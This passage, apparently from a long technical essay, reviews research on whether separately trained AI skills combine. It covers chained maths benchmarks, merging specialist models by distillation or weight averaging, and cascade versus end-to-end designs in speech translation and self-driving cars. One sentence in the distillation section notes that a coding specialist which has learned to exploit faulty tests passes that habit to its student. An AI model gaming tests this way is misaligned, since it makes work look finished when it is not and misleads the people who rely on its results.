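Men and colleagues conclude that atomic skills don't combine by themselves and that a small number of longer examples is enough to start them combining. The first row supports a slightly different conclusion, that the model had learned to plan only short tasks. Those tasks had up to five steps, so the model had already practised combining recipes, but it still failed when a task needed a sixth step. Its training was supervised, so this result agrees with the comparisons in which Yuan's model and the data-structure models extended poorly beyond their training examples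 unless they practised by reinforcement learning.

The claim about a small share of long examples also needs qualification. For middle-length tasks, 5% of the examples produced most of the gain that 50% did. For long tasks, 5% raised the model's success rate only to 11.46%, and it needed far more to do well. With all the middle-length examples and no long ones, the model succeeded in 87.66% of individual attempts at middle-length tasks, but after the researchers added 5% of the long examples, it succeeded in only 41.59%. Combining skills doesn't explain why extra examples would halve performance on shorter tasks. Small differences between these training runs are therefore weak evidence, though the collapse in the first row is too large to dismiss.

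A version of the model that wrote out what each step would produce before acting succeeded more often than one that chose its actions directly, by about 9 percentage points on short tasks and 46 points on long ones. Errors in the examples did the most damage on longer tasks. When two thirds of the ways of presenting the solutions involved poor decisions, the model could still do some short tasks, but it almost never succeeded on medium-length or long ones.

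In later experiments, Men and colleagues compared outcome rewards with on-policy distillation, in which a teacher model corrects every token the student writes. Distillation worked over a wider range of task lengths and starting models, because outcome rewards reinforced some wrong decisions along with the right ones. This result is direct evidence for the argument about credit assignment, although the comparison assumes an ideal teacher, which developers don't have when they train new abilities.

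### Chained mathematics problems

Invented tasks let researchers control what a model knows, but they don't show whether larger models behave the same way on ordinary problems. *R-HORIZON* (2025) chained existing mathematics problems. If the answer to one problem is 12 and the next problem mentions 30 apples, the chained version replaces 30 with "the answer to the previous problem plus 18", so the model has to solve the first problem to get the second right.

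Even strong models lost accuracy on such chains. DeepSeek-R1 solved 87.3% of the 2025 AIME problems individually, but only 24.6% of chains of five. If every problem were equally hard and errors were independent, it would have solved about 51% of the chains. A large Qwen3 model fell from 92.3% to 29.2% on the same problems. On the 2024 problems, however, it fell from 93.7% to 69.2%, close to the 72% expected under the same assumptions, so chaining does not always lower accuracy much more than errors on the individual problems would.

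Most of the errors were ordinary mistakes within a problem, and few came from passing an answer to the next one. These mistakes became more common as chains grew, and models often stopped before reaching the end. For these models, staying accurate over long reasoning seems to have been harder than connecting the problems.

The researchers then trained a model with seven billion parameters on single problems or on chains. By default, only the final answer earned a reward. These are the success rates in percent, for AIME problems from 2024 and for chains of eight from MATH500, an easier set:

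| Training | One AIME problem | Two chained | Eight chained (MATH500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3 | 16.4 | 11.8 |
| Single problems | 57.9 | 16.7 | 8.4 |
| Chains of two | 65.4 | 34.1 | 21.4 |
| Chains of two, reward only if both answers are right | 64.6 | 38.8 | 26.8 |
| Chains of four | 62.9 | 34.8 | 50.6 |

Training on single problems raised the score on single problems by almost ten points but barely changed the score on chains. Training on chains of two improved both scores. The length of the training tasks also mattered, since chains of four prepared models for chains of eight far better than shorter tasks did. Checking both answers also improved results on chains, which slightly supports checking intermediate results.

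*Composition-RL* (2026) extended this to models with up to 30 billion parameters. It trained them on pairs of problems and tested them on chains of three. The smallest model, with four billion parameters, succeeded 69% of the time, compared with 40% when trained on the original problems. The largest succeeded 78% of the time, compared with 58%.

Chaining is an easy way to combine skills, though, because the question shows where one problem ends and the next begins. In *OMEGA* (2025), models practised two mathematical skills separately and then had to use both in one solution. They often scored above 69% on the individual skills but almost always failed to combine them. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the lack of combined problems in training, which is plausible given the results with chains. But neither chaining study shows that practice on combined problems would have taught a model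 to choose two skills that aren't named in the question.

### How much of the whole a model has to practise

In these experiments, models needed both the individual skills and some practice at combining them, but the results differ on which stage of training should provide that practice. In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, Ma and Anand (2026) had models with four to 32 billion parameters write short programs from known building blocks. A handful of supervised examples taught the models to combine the blocks when no shortcut could solve the examples, while ten times as many examples with shortcuts did not. Reinforcement learning preserved the ability but didn't extend it to deeper combinations. Yuan's experiment had almost the opposite result. The difference may come from the quality of the examples, because rejection fine-tuning can use only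 solutions that the model already produces.

Skills that combine well in one arrangement can also fail in another. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, models learned Countdown solutions with two equal halves, such as (a + b) × (c − d), before lopsided ones. Solutions with most of the operations on the right, such as a − (b × (c + d)), remained unreliable even when they were no deeper than others the models had mastered.

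The evidence from practical tasks is thin. The study of data structures included a small test in which models turned requests into calls to software tools. Training on requests that needed one call didn't prepare a model for requests that needed several, while training on several calls prepared it for both. But the test used parallel calls, which don't depend on one another's results, so it provides little evidence about long chains of dependent steps. None of these training experiments used a model near the size of the largest commercial ones, whose pretraining data already contains many worked solutions with multiple steps. Those models have probably never been limited to learning skills separately, whereas Yuan's model was trained on its functions only one at a time.

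For developers, the most useful result may be that practice on short combinations can prepare a model for somewhat longer ones. In the earlier bottle-robot calculation, an untrained policy completes all ten stages about once in 1,024 attempts, but any two consecutive stages once in four. Practice on pairs would therefore provide frequent rewards while still teaching the robot to connect its skills. It probably wouldn't be enough for all ten stages, because success fell quickly with each added function in Yuan's experiment and chains of four worked much better than chains of two. Developers would have to lengthen the combinations gradually, which would mean training a single policy on a curriculum instead of training the skills separately.

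The skills in most of these experiments are also much smaller than the ones developers train separately. A coding specialist practises on whole coding tasks, each of which combines many operations. Men and colleagues come closest to testing what happens when such specialists are merged. They trained one student on corrections from several teachers, each from a different crafting environment. When the environments required compatible ways of planning, the student could apply what it had learned even in environments it hadn't trained on. But it learned from the new teacher and forgot much of what it had known when the environments required completely conflicting ways of planning.

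## Developers' reports: training specialists and merging them into one model

In 2026, several companies reorganised the last phase of training their language models. They trained specialists from one base model, each with its own data and rewards, then merged them into the single model they released. This is large-scale separate training, though it differs in several ways from what the argument proposes.

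### One base model and many specialists

DeepSeek (2026), a Chinese AI company, released two V4 models on April 24. The larger has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token. On the models' download page, DeepSeek says it first trained both on more than 32 trillion tokens of text, then trained specialists independently and combined them.

The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) says that each specialist first learned from worked examples in its domain, such as mathematics or coding, and then practised by reinforcement learning with prompts and rewards for that domain. The previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2, had gone through a stage of mixed reinforcement learning, in which one model practises in many domains at once. For V4, DeepSeek replaced that stage entirely with multi-teacher on-policy distillation, with more than ten specialists teaching one student model.

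Some of the specialists differ in how long they reason rather than in subject. V4 has three modes, from quick answers to very long reasoning, and DeepSeek trained separate specialists for them with different penalties for length. For work that no program can check, DeepSeek used rubrics and trained the same network to write answers and to grade them, so those two skills were trained together.

DeepSeek says that distillation avoids the loss of performance common in weight merging and mixed reinforcement learning. But its account of this stage includes no ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces one component to measure its effect. By DeepSeek's own figures, the larger V4 model solved 80.6% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. A model made this way can evidently compete with the best of its time, at least on a benchmark with known faults. But V4 also had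 a new architecture, so the score is weak evidence of how much the merging contributed.

Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash used the method before DeepSeek, at the start of the year. Other developers followed, dividing the skills differently. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model with 250 billion parameters, built from twelve specialists. Three cover reasoning, five tool use, and four conduct, including safety and when not to answer. *Motif 3* (2026) reports seven specialists, and *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) reports five, most of them for different kinds of programming and tool use.

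The American company Reflection trained most of the skills that other companies gave to separate specialists in one large run of reinforcement learning. According to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a single agentic expert covered software engineering, terminal use, mathematics and science, competitive coding, web search and professional work. Reflection trained the model's conduct separately and merged it with the expert's skills by on-policy distillation.

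### How a specialist corrects the student

In multi-teacher on-policy distillation, the specialist for the prompt's domain reads the answer that the student has written. At each position t, the training program compares two sets of probabilities for the next token, given everything the student has written so far. With p_t for the student's probabilities and q_t for the specialist's, the loss for an answer of T tokens is

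$$L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_t \,\|\, q_t), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_t \,\|\, q_t) = \sum_v p_t(v)\,\log\frac{p_t(v)}{q_t(v)}$$

where v runs over all possible tokens. The term on the right is the reverse KL divergence. It is zero if the two sets of probabilities agree. Because it weights every token by the student's own probability, the student pays a high price for favouring a token that the specialist considers unlikely, and a low one for ignoring some of the specialist's alternatives.

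Suppose the prompt is to work out 2 + 3 × 4, and the student wrongly adds first. It writes three tokens, "5", "×" and "4". For simplicity, all tokens other than the two most relevant ones count as a single option:

| Token written | Options | Student's probabilities | Specialist's probabilities | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "5" | "5", "2", other | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.10, 0.80, 0.10 | 0.78 |
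| "×" | "×", "wait", other | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.50, 0.45, 0.05 | 0.42 |
| "4" | "4", "3", other | 0.96, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.96, 0.02, 0.02 | 0 |

The divergence for the first token is 0.6 log(0.6/0.1) + 0.3 log(0.3/0.8) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.1) = 0.78. The loss for the whole answer is the average of the three tokens' divergences, 0.40. Training then makes "5" less likely as a first token and "2" more likely, and leaves the probability of the third token unchanged. An outcome reward would have discouraged all three tokens equally, although "4" was a reasonable way to continue after "5 ×".

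The second row shows why the student should learn on its own answers. The specialist would have started with "2 + 12", so a student that only copied the specialist's answers would never see text that starts with "5" and would get no practice at writing "wait" after that mistake. A robot's skill has the same problem when the previous skill leaves the robot in an unfamiliar position. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* argues that this mismatch between training and use does the most damage to a model that must work in every domain at once. But the specialist may never have written a solution like the student's, so its guidance on how to continue one may be poor.

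Developers disagree about how much feedback to use. DeepSeek and Solar Open 2 compare the probabilities of every token in the vocabulary, as in the table. Solar Open 2 has 196,608 possible tokens at each position, so to reduce the amount of data, its specialists send 4,096 internal numbers from which the student's computers can calculate all the probabilities. *Motif 3* describes a version that needs less data because it uses only the specialist's probability for the token the student chose. In the example, the program would learn that "5" was a bad first token but not that "2" was a good one. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) suggests that leaving out the other tokens' probabilities may do more harm when a student learns from many specialists than from one.

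Solar Open 2 and Motif 3 also leave out rewards for correct results at this stage. The student then needs only one attempt per prompt, whereas the usual kind of reinforcement learning compares several. Solar Open 2's report acknowledges that the student will have little opportunity to surpass its teachers, and lists the absence of a reward to exploit as an advantage. But if a coding specialist has already learned to exploit faulty tests, the student will learn to do the same.

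### Merging the weights directly

A company can also skip the extra training and combine the specialists' parameters. In task arithmetic, a common form of weight merging, the merged model has the parameters

$$\theta = \theta_{\text{base}} + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k\,(\theta_k - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

where θ_k belongs to specialist k and α_k sets how much of that specialist's change to keep. If every α_k is 1/K, this is a plain average of the specialists.

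Averaging two networks with different random starting weights would usually produce nonsense, for the same reason that directly stitching their layers together fails. Specialists avoid this problem because they start as identical copies. Reinforcement learning may also change them very little. Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026) found in *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* that reinforcement learning had moved each weight in the models they examined by about one step of the 16-bit number format in which the developers had released them.

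Yang and colleagues tried to get the benefit of distillation without training. They treated every layer as a separate problem. If a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix, the merged matrix should give the same output as each specialist's matrix W_d on the inputs that this specialist receives. The best compromise has an exact solution,

$$W^* = \Big(\sum_d W_d\,G_d\Big)\Big(\sum_d G_d\Big)^{-1}$$

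where G_d is the average of xxᵀ over specialist d's inputs. With a single weight, suppose the mathematics specialist has the value 2 and the coding specialist 4. If the average squared input is 9 in mathematics and 1 in coding, the merged weight is (2 × 9 + 4 × 1)/10 = 2.2. A plain average would be 3. The result stays near 2 because an error there would change the mathematics specialist's output much more.

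The inputs came from the specialists' own answers to 256 problems in each domain. A few of the mathematics specialist's answers ended by repeating the same text until they reached the length limit, so they made up a much larger share of the text than of the answers. When the researchers included these answers, the method did no better than task arithmetic on the 2025 AIME problems. Excluding them allowed it to match the mathematics specialist when both used the same number format.

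In the main comparison, the merged model averaged 61.1% over five mathematics and two coding benchmarks, compared with 59.8% for the mathematics specialist and 53.6% for the coding specialist. This average favours the merged model because each specialist is weak in the other's domain. Compared with the specialist in each benchmark's domain, the merged model scored higher on one benchmark, the same on one and lower on five. Its largest loss was on the 2025 AIME problems, where it scored 38.3% and the mathematics specialist scored 43.3%. That benchmark has only thirty problems, and Yang and colleagues attribute most of the loss to the number format.

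They conclude that the training in distillation may be unnecessary for specialists that share a base model. But their comparison did not include a distilled student, and plain task arithmetic did as well as their method on the three easier benchmarks where they tested both.

### How much of the specialists' gain survives

Two studies from November 2026 compared training methods more directly. Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Consolidate*, worked at the Chinese video company Kuaishou with a model of 35 billion parameters and six specialists. Each specialist had gone through extensive supervised training and then reinforcement learning, so they had moved further from their common starting point than specialists in most earlier studies. The researchers measured how much of the specialists' average gain over the original model each method recovered:

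| Method | Gain recovered |
|---|---|
| Supervised training on the specialists' correct answers | 10.7% |
| Averaging the weights | 24.1% |
| Matching the specialists' probabilities on the specialists' answers | 24.2% |
| Plain multi-teacher on-policy distillation | 30.0% |
| Best weight merging method | 42.3% |
| Best earlier distillation method | 79.8% |
| Full method of Liang and colleagues | 97.0% |

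The best earlier method comes from *No Pain, More Gain* (2026), which also found that plain distillation can fail to recover some specialists' abilities. The method starts with a student made by averaging the specialists' weights. During distillation, it adds more of a specialist's weight changes if the student is lagging in that specialist's domain.

The percentages make the differences look larger than they are. The original model scored 70.1 on average and the specialists 73.7, a gain of 3.6 points, so the difference between recovering 79.8% and 97.0% of that gain is about 0.6 points. In a second test with a public model of four billion parameters, Liang and colleagues recovered 97.5%, compared with 94.1% for the earlier method.

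These are the results for each domain in the first test. Overlap is the share of the student's 32 most likely next tokens that are also among the specialist's 32 most likely, measured before training:

| Domain | Average answer (tokens) | Overlap (%) | Original model | Specialist | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 1,100 | 85.5 | 59.3 | 61.6 | 62.9 |
| Domain reasoning | 1,300 | 79.8 | 64.5 | 69.6 | 68.8 |
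| Business understanding | 2,000 | 78.7 | 76.9 | 81.3 | 80.9 |
| Instruction following | 2,800 | 77.6 | 71.7 | 75.7 | 75.6 |
| Business tasks with tools | 5,400 | 75.8 | 72.9 | 74.6 | 74.3 |
| General reasoning | 5,500 | 68.8 | 75.3 | 79.2 | 78.9 |

The merged model did slightly worse than the specialist in five of the six domains, where it recovered about 90% of the specialists' gain. It did better than the specialist in perception, which raises the average. The results in four of the domains come entirely from internal benchmarks that Kuaishou did not publish.

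The table also contains some evidence about long tasks, though Liang and colleagues don't discuss it that way. The overlap falls with every increase in answer length. Averaging the weights made the model worse than the original in only two domains, general reasoning and business tasks with tools, and these had the longest answers. Specialists for longer tasks may be harder to merge, but six specialists are too few to be sure, and their training differed in other ways. The full method also removed most of the difference, since its final losses don't grow with answer length.

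Plain distillation did badly partly because it gave every token equal weight, so domains with long answers dominated the loss. Business tasks with tools got the most weight, yet the model ended up worse at them than before training. Liang and colleagues averaged the loss within each answer first and then gave every specialist equal weight. Their full method recovered 91.3% before a final refinement stage. That fell to 60.7% without the change in averaging, and to 71.4% when the student started as the original model rather than as an average of all the models. The method also used an additional teacher, a frozen copy of the student's starting point, to keep the student from drifting too far. Without it, the method recovered 60.8%.

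They also trained mainly on prompts that the specialist could solve and the original model could not. Random prompts gave a lower loss, meaning that the student's probabilities were closer to its teachers', but the student recovered less of their ability, so a developer who monitored only the loss would have chosen the worse method. Random prompts presumably helped less because the student and teachers already gave similar probabilities on most of them.

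After the main training, general reasoning still lagged, so the developers added a short stage to train it separately. General reasoning rose by about two points, while business understanding and domain reasoning each fell by almost one. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* calls this kind of trade-off a see-saw effect and attributes it to weight merging and to supervised training in one domain after another, but it evidently occurs in distillation too.

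Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes*, reached a more favourable result for simple averaging. They had five specialists with 30 billion parameters that answered questions about images, and tested them on 19 public benchmarks:

| Domain | Base model | Best specialist | Averaged weights | Averaged, then distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and mathematics | 58.3 | 72.9 | 67.5 | 71.0 |
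| General questions about images | 58.2 | 66.4 | 62.3 | 64.9 |
| Documents and charts | 71.8 | 79.6 | 77.0 | 77.8 |
| Finding items on a screen | 51.3 | 79.7 | 77.0 | 78.3 |
| Understanding physical scenes | 51.0 | 56.0 | 54.3 | 57.1 |
| Average | 58.1 | 70.9 | 67.6 | 69.8 |

Averaging alone closed 74% of the gap between the base model and the best specialists, far more than the 24.1% at Kuaishou. Much of the difference is probably because the document and screen specialists started from models trained on several domains together, so they were already good at most of the other domains. Liang and colleagues' original model also started much closer in performance to its specialists, so mainly the harder gains remained.

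Distillation then added 2.2 points in 50 training steps, but the merged model remained 1.4 to 1.9 points behind the best specialist in four of the five domains. With more training, the average stayed between 69.4 and 69.7 up to step 200.

Both studies support training the student on its own answers, but they found benefits of different sizes. Chang and colleagues' model scored 69.8 with this method and 68.6 when trained on fixed answers from the specialists, which lost about half of the gain from distillation. At Kuaishou, the same change made only a small difference to plain distillation, which had more serious problems. Chang and colleagues also cite a study of text models in which carefully tuned training on the specialists' answers did as well as distillation.

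The evidence against Motif 3's less compute-intensive feedback, which uses only the probability of the chosen token, is more consistent. When Chang and colleagues used this feedback, distillation added 0.5 points, compared with 1.7 to 2.0 when they included several or all of the alternative tokens. Liang and colleagues lost almost 19 percentage points of recovery when they switched to using only the chosen token's probability.

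The studies disagree about balancing the domains. Chang and colleagues got their best results by giving every token equal weight, the choice that had done so much harm at Kuaishou. When they removed the three balancing mechanisms from an earlier method, its score improved from 68.5 to 69.0. A merging method can thus work well with one set of specialists and poorly with another, which is a reason to be careful with companies' claims about their own methods.

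### The missing comparison with mixed training

None of these experiments includes mixed reinforcement learning, the method that DeepSeek replaced. This comparison matters most for the argument, because developers would not need specialists if one model could train in all the domains at once and do just as well.

Chang and colleagues' nearest substitute is a model trained on pooled examples from several domains. It scored 65.9, below the averaged specialists at 67.6. But the specialists had all gone through reinforcement learning, and the pooled model had not. When the researchers added reinforcement learning on documents alone to the pooled model, they got the documents specialist, which averaged 68.4 across all five domains. Reinforcement learning in all five might have raised the pooled model's score further.

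A fair comparison would also have to include the compute used to train the specialists. Merging itself takes little compute, with Chang and colleagues using 89 GPU-hours and Liang and colleagues 585. These figures leave out the reinforcement learning that gave the specialists their skills. In mixed training, the developer could use all of that compute to train the one model.

DeepSeek's decision to give up mixed training is some evidence in favour of specialists, since the company had used both approaches. But a company may prefer specialists for reasons other than performance. For example, its teams can work in parallel and retrain one specialist without disturbing the others.

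### Keeping the specialists behind a router

Merging would be unnecessary if a company kept all the specialists and sent each prompt to the right one. The results above show how well a router that never made a mistake would do, because it would get the best specialist's score in every domain:

| Study | Perfect router | Merged model |
|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | 73.7 | 73.6 |
| Chang and colleagues | 70.9 | 69.8 |
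| Yang and colleagues | 62.8 | 61.1 |

By this measure, merging loses 0.1 to 1.7 points. A real router would also make mistakes, and the company would have to store and run every specialist. For the larger DeepSeek-V4 model, that could mean more than ten networks of 1.6 trillion parameters each.

FlexOlmo, which the Allen Institute for AI presented in 2025, reduces that cost by separating only part of the network. Each owner of private data trains an expert module on that data, next to a frozen copy of a public model. The modules then go into one network, where a router selects which of them process each token. The owners never have to share their data and can withdraw a module later. Nobody can remove a specialist from DeepSeek-V4 this way. FlexOlmo's modules are still not fully independent, since they all learn to work with the same public model.

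### Domains are not steps

The practice supports the claim that separate training makes rewards easier to write. A developer can reward a mathematics specialist for correct answers, a coding specialist for passing tests and a third for following a rubric, without deciding how to weigh these rewards against each other. DeepSeek's specialists for short and long reasoning are a clear case, because their rewards conflict. The developer still has to do some of this balancing when merging the specialists, as the disputes over how to weight them show.

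It provides much less support for the rest of the argument. The specialists share almost everything they know about language and the world because they start from the same pretrained model. Liang and colleagues say their method relies on this and leave merging unrelated networks to future work. The student is also a single network, and distillation adjusts all of it together.

The specialists also divide the work by domain, while the argument is about dividing one long task into steps. The equivalent for a household robot would be training one copy to pour a glass of water, another to fold laundry and a third to load a dishwasher. Each copy would still have the credit assignment problem over its whole task. A coding specialist that learns to repair software by reinforcement learning also has a long task with a late reward. Distillation gives the student feedback on every token, but a specialist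 must first learn the task without such feedback.

In most of these methods, each prompt also goes to a single specialist. A user might ask the merged model to find a library's documentation, work out a formula from it and then write the code. No specialist may have practised that sequence, and none of the studies tested it. The best result of this kind comes from Chang and colleagues' physical-scenes domain, where the merged model beat the best specialist. It kept strengths from two other specialists and added its teacher's, but these strengths showed up on different benchmarks. Controlled experiments with invented tasks suggest that models usually need some practice at combining skills.

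Beam is the hardest of these models to reconcile with the claim about declining returns. Reflection says that its agentic expert generated over 100 million attempts in four weeks of reinforcement learning on about 10,500 processors, and that performance kept improving with more compute, with no sign of a plateau. The company is reporting on its own product, and performance can keep rising even if each further point takes more compute than the last. But Reflection was training one model on many kinds of long task. It kept only capability and conduct separate, and the difficulty of training those together is more likely to come from conflicting rewards than from the length of the tasks.

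## Systems in use: keeping the parts separate or training the whole

The reports on merged specialists don't compare them with one model trained on everything. Speech translation researchers have made such comparisons for years, because teams build both designs for the same job and run them on the same tests. Self-driving cars and language-model agents offer looser comparisons.

### Speech translation

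A cascade has two separately trained parts. To translate spoken English into German, a recogniser first turns the recording into English text, and a translator then turns that text into German. A direct model turns the recording straight into German.

The translator in a cascade receives only the recogniser's transcript, not the recording. If the recogniser outputs "fifteen" when the speaker said "fifty", the translator produces a fluent German sentence with the wrong number, a problem known as error propagation. The transcript also loses tone of voice. Rising pitch at the end can make "You're leaving tomorrow" a surprised question, but a transcript that ends in a full stop makes it a statement. If the output must also be speech, a synthesiser adds a third stage at which errors can build up, as *Timbre-Aware LLM-based Direct Speech-to-Speech Translation Extendable to Multiple Language Pairs*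 (2026) points out. But the same paper credits cascades from Google and Huawei with progress in preserving intonation and the speaker's voice, so engineers can pass on some of this information separately from the transcript.

In return, a cascade can use far more data. Transcribed recordings and translated texts are plentiful, but recordings paired with translations are scarce. *Hearing to Translate* (Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues, 2025) gives this scarcity as a main reason direct models have struggled.

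The balance between cascades and direct models has shifted more than once in the yearly evaluations of the International Conference on Spoken Language Translation (IWSLT). The oldest task in these evaluations is to translate recorded speech without the time limits of live interpreting, according to IWSLT's *Offline ST track* (2026). For several years direct models drew closer to cascades, until it was unclear which design was better. According to Papi and colleagues' summary of the results, cascades were ahead again in 2024 and 2025, especially those that used a large language model as the translator. A cascade could adopt a better translator as soon as one existed, without new recordings.

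*KIT's Offline Speech Translation and Instruction Following Submission for IWSLT 2025* (Koneru, Züfle and colleagues, 2025) shows how the choice between separate parts and end-to-end training can depend on the job. For offline translation, the team used several speech recognisers, a language model that combined their transcripts, and a translation step followed by a refinement step. For a track in which one system had to follow many kinds of spoken-language instructions, they built an end-to-end model.

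In December 2025, Papi and colleagues compared 22 systems, all with fewer than 32 billion parameters. Twelve were cascades, and four were speech models that can translate directly. The other six were SpeechLLMs, which feed the output of an audio encoder into a language model. These are some of their scores for translation out of English, on an automatic measure where a difference of two points is usually large enough for people to notice:

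| System | Design | Clean sentences | European Parliament | Noisy online videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seamless | Direct | 88.6 | 77.1 | 26.6 |
| Seamless, then Aya | Cascade | 93.2 | 91.0 | 36.6 |
| Whisper, then Aya | Cascade | 93.2 | 91.4 | 66.2 |
| Canary, then Aya | Cascade | 93.6 | 92.3 | 66.1 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | SpeechLLM | 71.0 | 68.3 | 39.8 |
| Voxtral | SpeechLLM | 94.7 | 91.4 | 65.2 |
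| Qwen3-Omni | SpeechLLM | 94.4 | 91.8 | 66.3 |

The best SpeechLLMs and the best cascades perform about equally well. Papi and colleagues still call cascades the most reliable choice overall, because most other SpeechLLMs did much worse.

The table also contains a clear case of error propagation. Seamless and Whisper do equally well on clean sentences when the same language model, Aya, translates their transcripts. On the noisy videos, the cascade with Seamless scores almost 30 points less, and the translator can't make up for it. A developer can fix this by replacing the recogniser, without retraining anything. Swapping parts also let the researchers locate other faults. On a test of gender stereotypes, the gap between sentences about men and women changed from 26.1% to −3.9% when they kept Whisper but replaced the translator Gemma3 with Tower+.

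The SpeechLLMs are weaker evidence for end-to-end training than they look. Developers typically take the audio encoder from an existing speech model and the language model from text training, then connect them with an adapter, much like the stitching layers between image networks. These systems therefore benefit from the plentiful data used to train each part. *DirectSpeech2LLM* (2026) describes its system as end-to-end, but trained it on 1,000 hours of speech recognition data and no translation data. The system translated speech almost as well as the cascade it was compared with, which the paper treats as an upper limit.

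A direct model should have an advantage in conveying tone of voice because it receives the tone along with the words, but the scores above are for written translations and may not reflect this. *The Interspeech 2026 Challenge on Transfer of Pragmatic Intent in Speech-to-Speech Translation* (Ward, de Korte and colleagues, 2026) tested whether spoken translations convey what the speaker meant by an utterance. The best system was 1.2 points below human performance on a five-point scale. A direct model is unlikely to learn to use tone unless the training examples depend on it.

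In *Revisiting Direct Speech-to-Text Translation with Speech LLMs*, Pareras, Gállego and colleagues (2025) tested how the amount of data for the whole task affects speech translation. They trained language models with speech input to translate either directly or by writing a transcript first. Transcribing first usually works better because it can draw on the data for both steps. To get more examples of the whole task, they machine-translated the transcripts of a speech recognition corpus into six European languages. As they added more of this data, direct translation improved more consistently than transcribing first. They predict that it may become the better method as such collections grow. However, the added translations were made from transcripts and contain nothing about tone that the transcripts left out, so more data of this kind would make a direct model better at imitating a cascade.

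### Self-driving cars

A self-driving car has to perceive what is around it, predict what other road users will do and plan a path. Waymo, Tesla and Mobileye divide this work differently, but the differences are smaller than one would expect from their public arguments.

Waymo's early cars had one model for detecting pedestrians, another for tracking cars and another for traffic lights. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says that this became unmaintainable at scale and that the company moved to fewer, larger models. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the resulting system. One encoder combines data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. A slower vision-language model, trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a lane that is physically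 clear. A decoder uses the output of both to predict how other road users will move and to propose a path. Waymo trains smaller copies of its large models to run in the car.

Waymo's model has separate components, but it isn't an example of separate training, because gradients can pass through all of them during training. The company objects to what it calls pure end-to-end driving, in which a network turns raw pixels into steering commands. Its own model also produces results that engineers can inspect, such as objects and the layout of the road, and a separate system checks every proposed path before the car follows it.

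Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety standard at its scale (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). Neither the interview nor Waymo's blog post gives figures to support this. Waymo does have experience with end-to-end systems, since its researchers built EMMA, a model based on Gemini that turns camera images and text into a future path. But Axios notes that the standards Waymo recommends would favour the company with the longest record of testing.

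Tesla switched from separate modules to end-to-end training. Ashok Elluswamy, its head of AI, said the company used to prefer modules because they were much easier to debug, but found it very hard to write human values into code (Understanding AI, *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*). In one of his examples, a car could avoid a puddle by briefly entering an empty oncoming lane. To code that choice, a programmer would have to decide how bad it is to drive through the puddle and how bad it is to cross the line. Tesla instead trains one network on human driving. Teslarati quotes Elluswamy as saying that gradients flow from the controls all the way back to the sensor inputs.

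Advocates of separate skills deal with a sparse reward by writing smaller rewards, whereas Tesla gave up its modules and trained its system to imitate human drivers. Imitation also avoids the problem, because a recording of a human driver shows what to do at every moment of the trip. The bottle robot's engineers would need a similar supply of demonstrations to use imitation.

Mobileye separates the parts most explicitly. Its *Compound AI* (2025) assigns sensing, planning and acting to dedicated models, combined with some end-to-end learning. Mobileye's leaders at the time, Amnon Shashua and Shai Shalev-Shwartz, had argued for modules since 2016. In slides from a later presentation, Mobileye bases the case on two sources of error, bias and variance. Bias is the error that remains because a system's design can't represent the full complexity of reality. Variance is the error that comes from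 fitting the available examples too closely and failing on new ones. Built-in divisions and formulas, such as a calculation of the time until two cars would collide, add some bias but reduce variance.

Shashua has also given a practical reason to train planning separately. In Techtime's *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems*, he says perception can learn from real recordings, but planning needs far more data because a car's actions influence what other drivers do. A recording can't show how they would have reacted to a different manoeuvre. Mobileye therefore trains planning in simulation, where Shashua says the company can run a billion hours overnight. Separate training lets each part use the data that suits it. A planner that receives a list of objects and positions presumably doesn't need a simulator with realistic camera images.

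GM's *Compound AI* claims that the industry is converging on designs that combine end-to-end learning with some built-in structure. GM is promoting its own design, but Waymo's and Mobileye's accounts support the claim.

Safety records can't show which design is better. Waymo says its analysis covers more than 270 million driverless miles up to the end of June 2026. A year earlier, Fortune (2025) reported 100 million for Waymo and 7,000 for Tesla. Even if a fleet had no serious crashes in 7,000 miles, its true rate could be as high as about one every 2,300 miles, at the 95% confidence level. More driving would reduce that uncertainty, but the cars would still differ in other ways. Waymo uses lidar, radar and detailed maps as well as cameras, while Tesla relies on cameras. Waymo found that its models perceived their surroundings far better with all three kinds of sensor, so a lower crash rate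 could come from the sensors rather than the training method.

Routes matter too, because a mile on a quiet suburban road isn't equivalent to a mile in a city centre. When a person supervises the car, its safety record also reflects the crashes that person prevented. Thirumalai told Fortune that nobody can compare Waymo's system statistically with another, because companies don't measure safety in comparable ways. A fair test would put both designs in identical cars on the same routes.

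### Language-model agents

Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5 in early 2026 with a feature called Agent Swarm. One copy of the model acts as an orchestrator, which can create sub-agents, assign each a task and use their answers. According to the technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot trained only the orchestrator at this stage. The sub-agents ran on fixed copies of the model from earlier in training, and the orchestrator received their answers as input, like the text of a web page.

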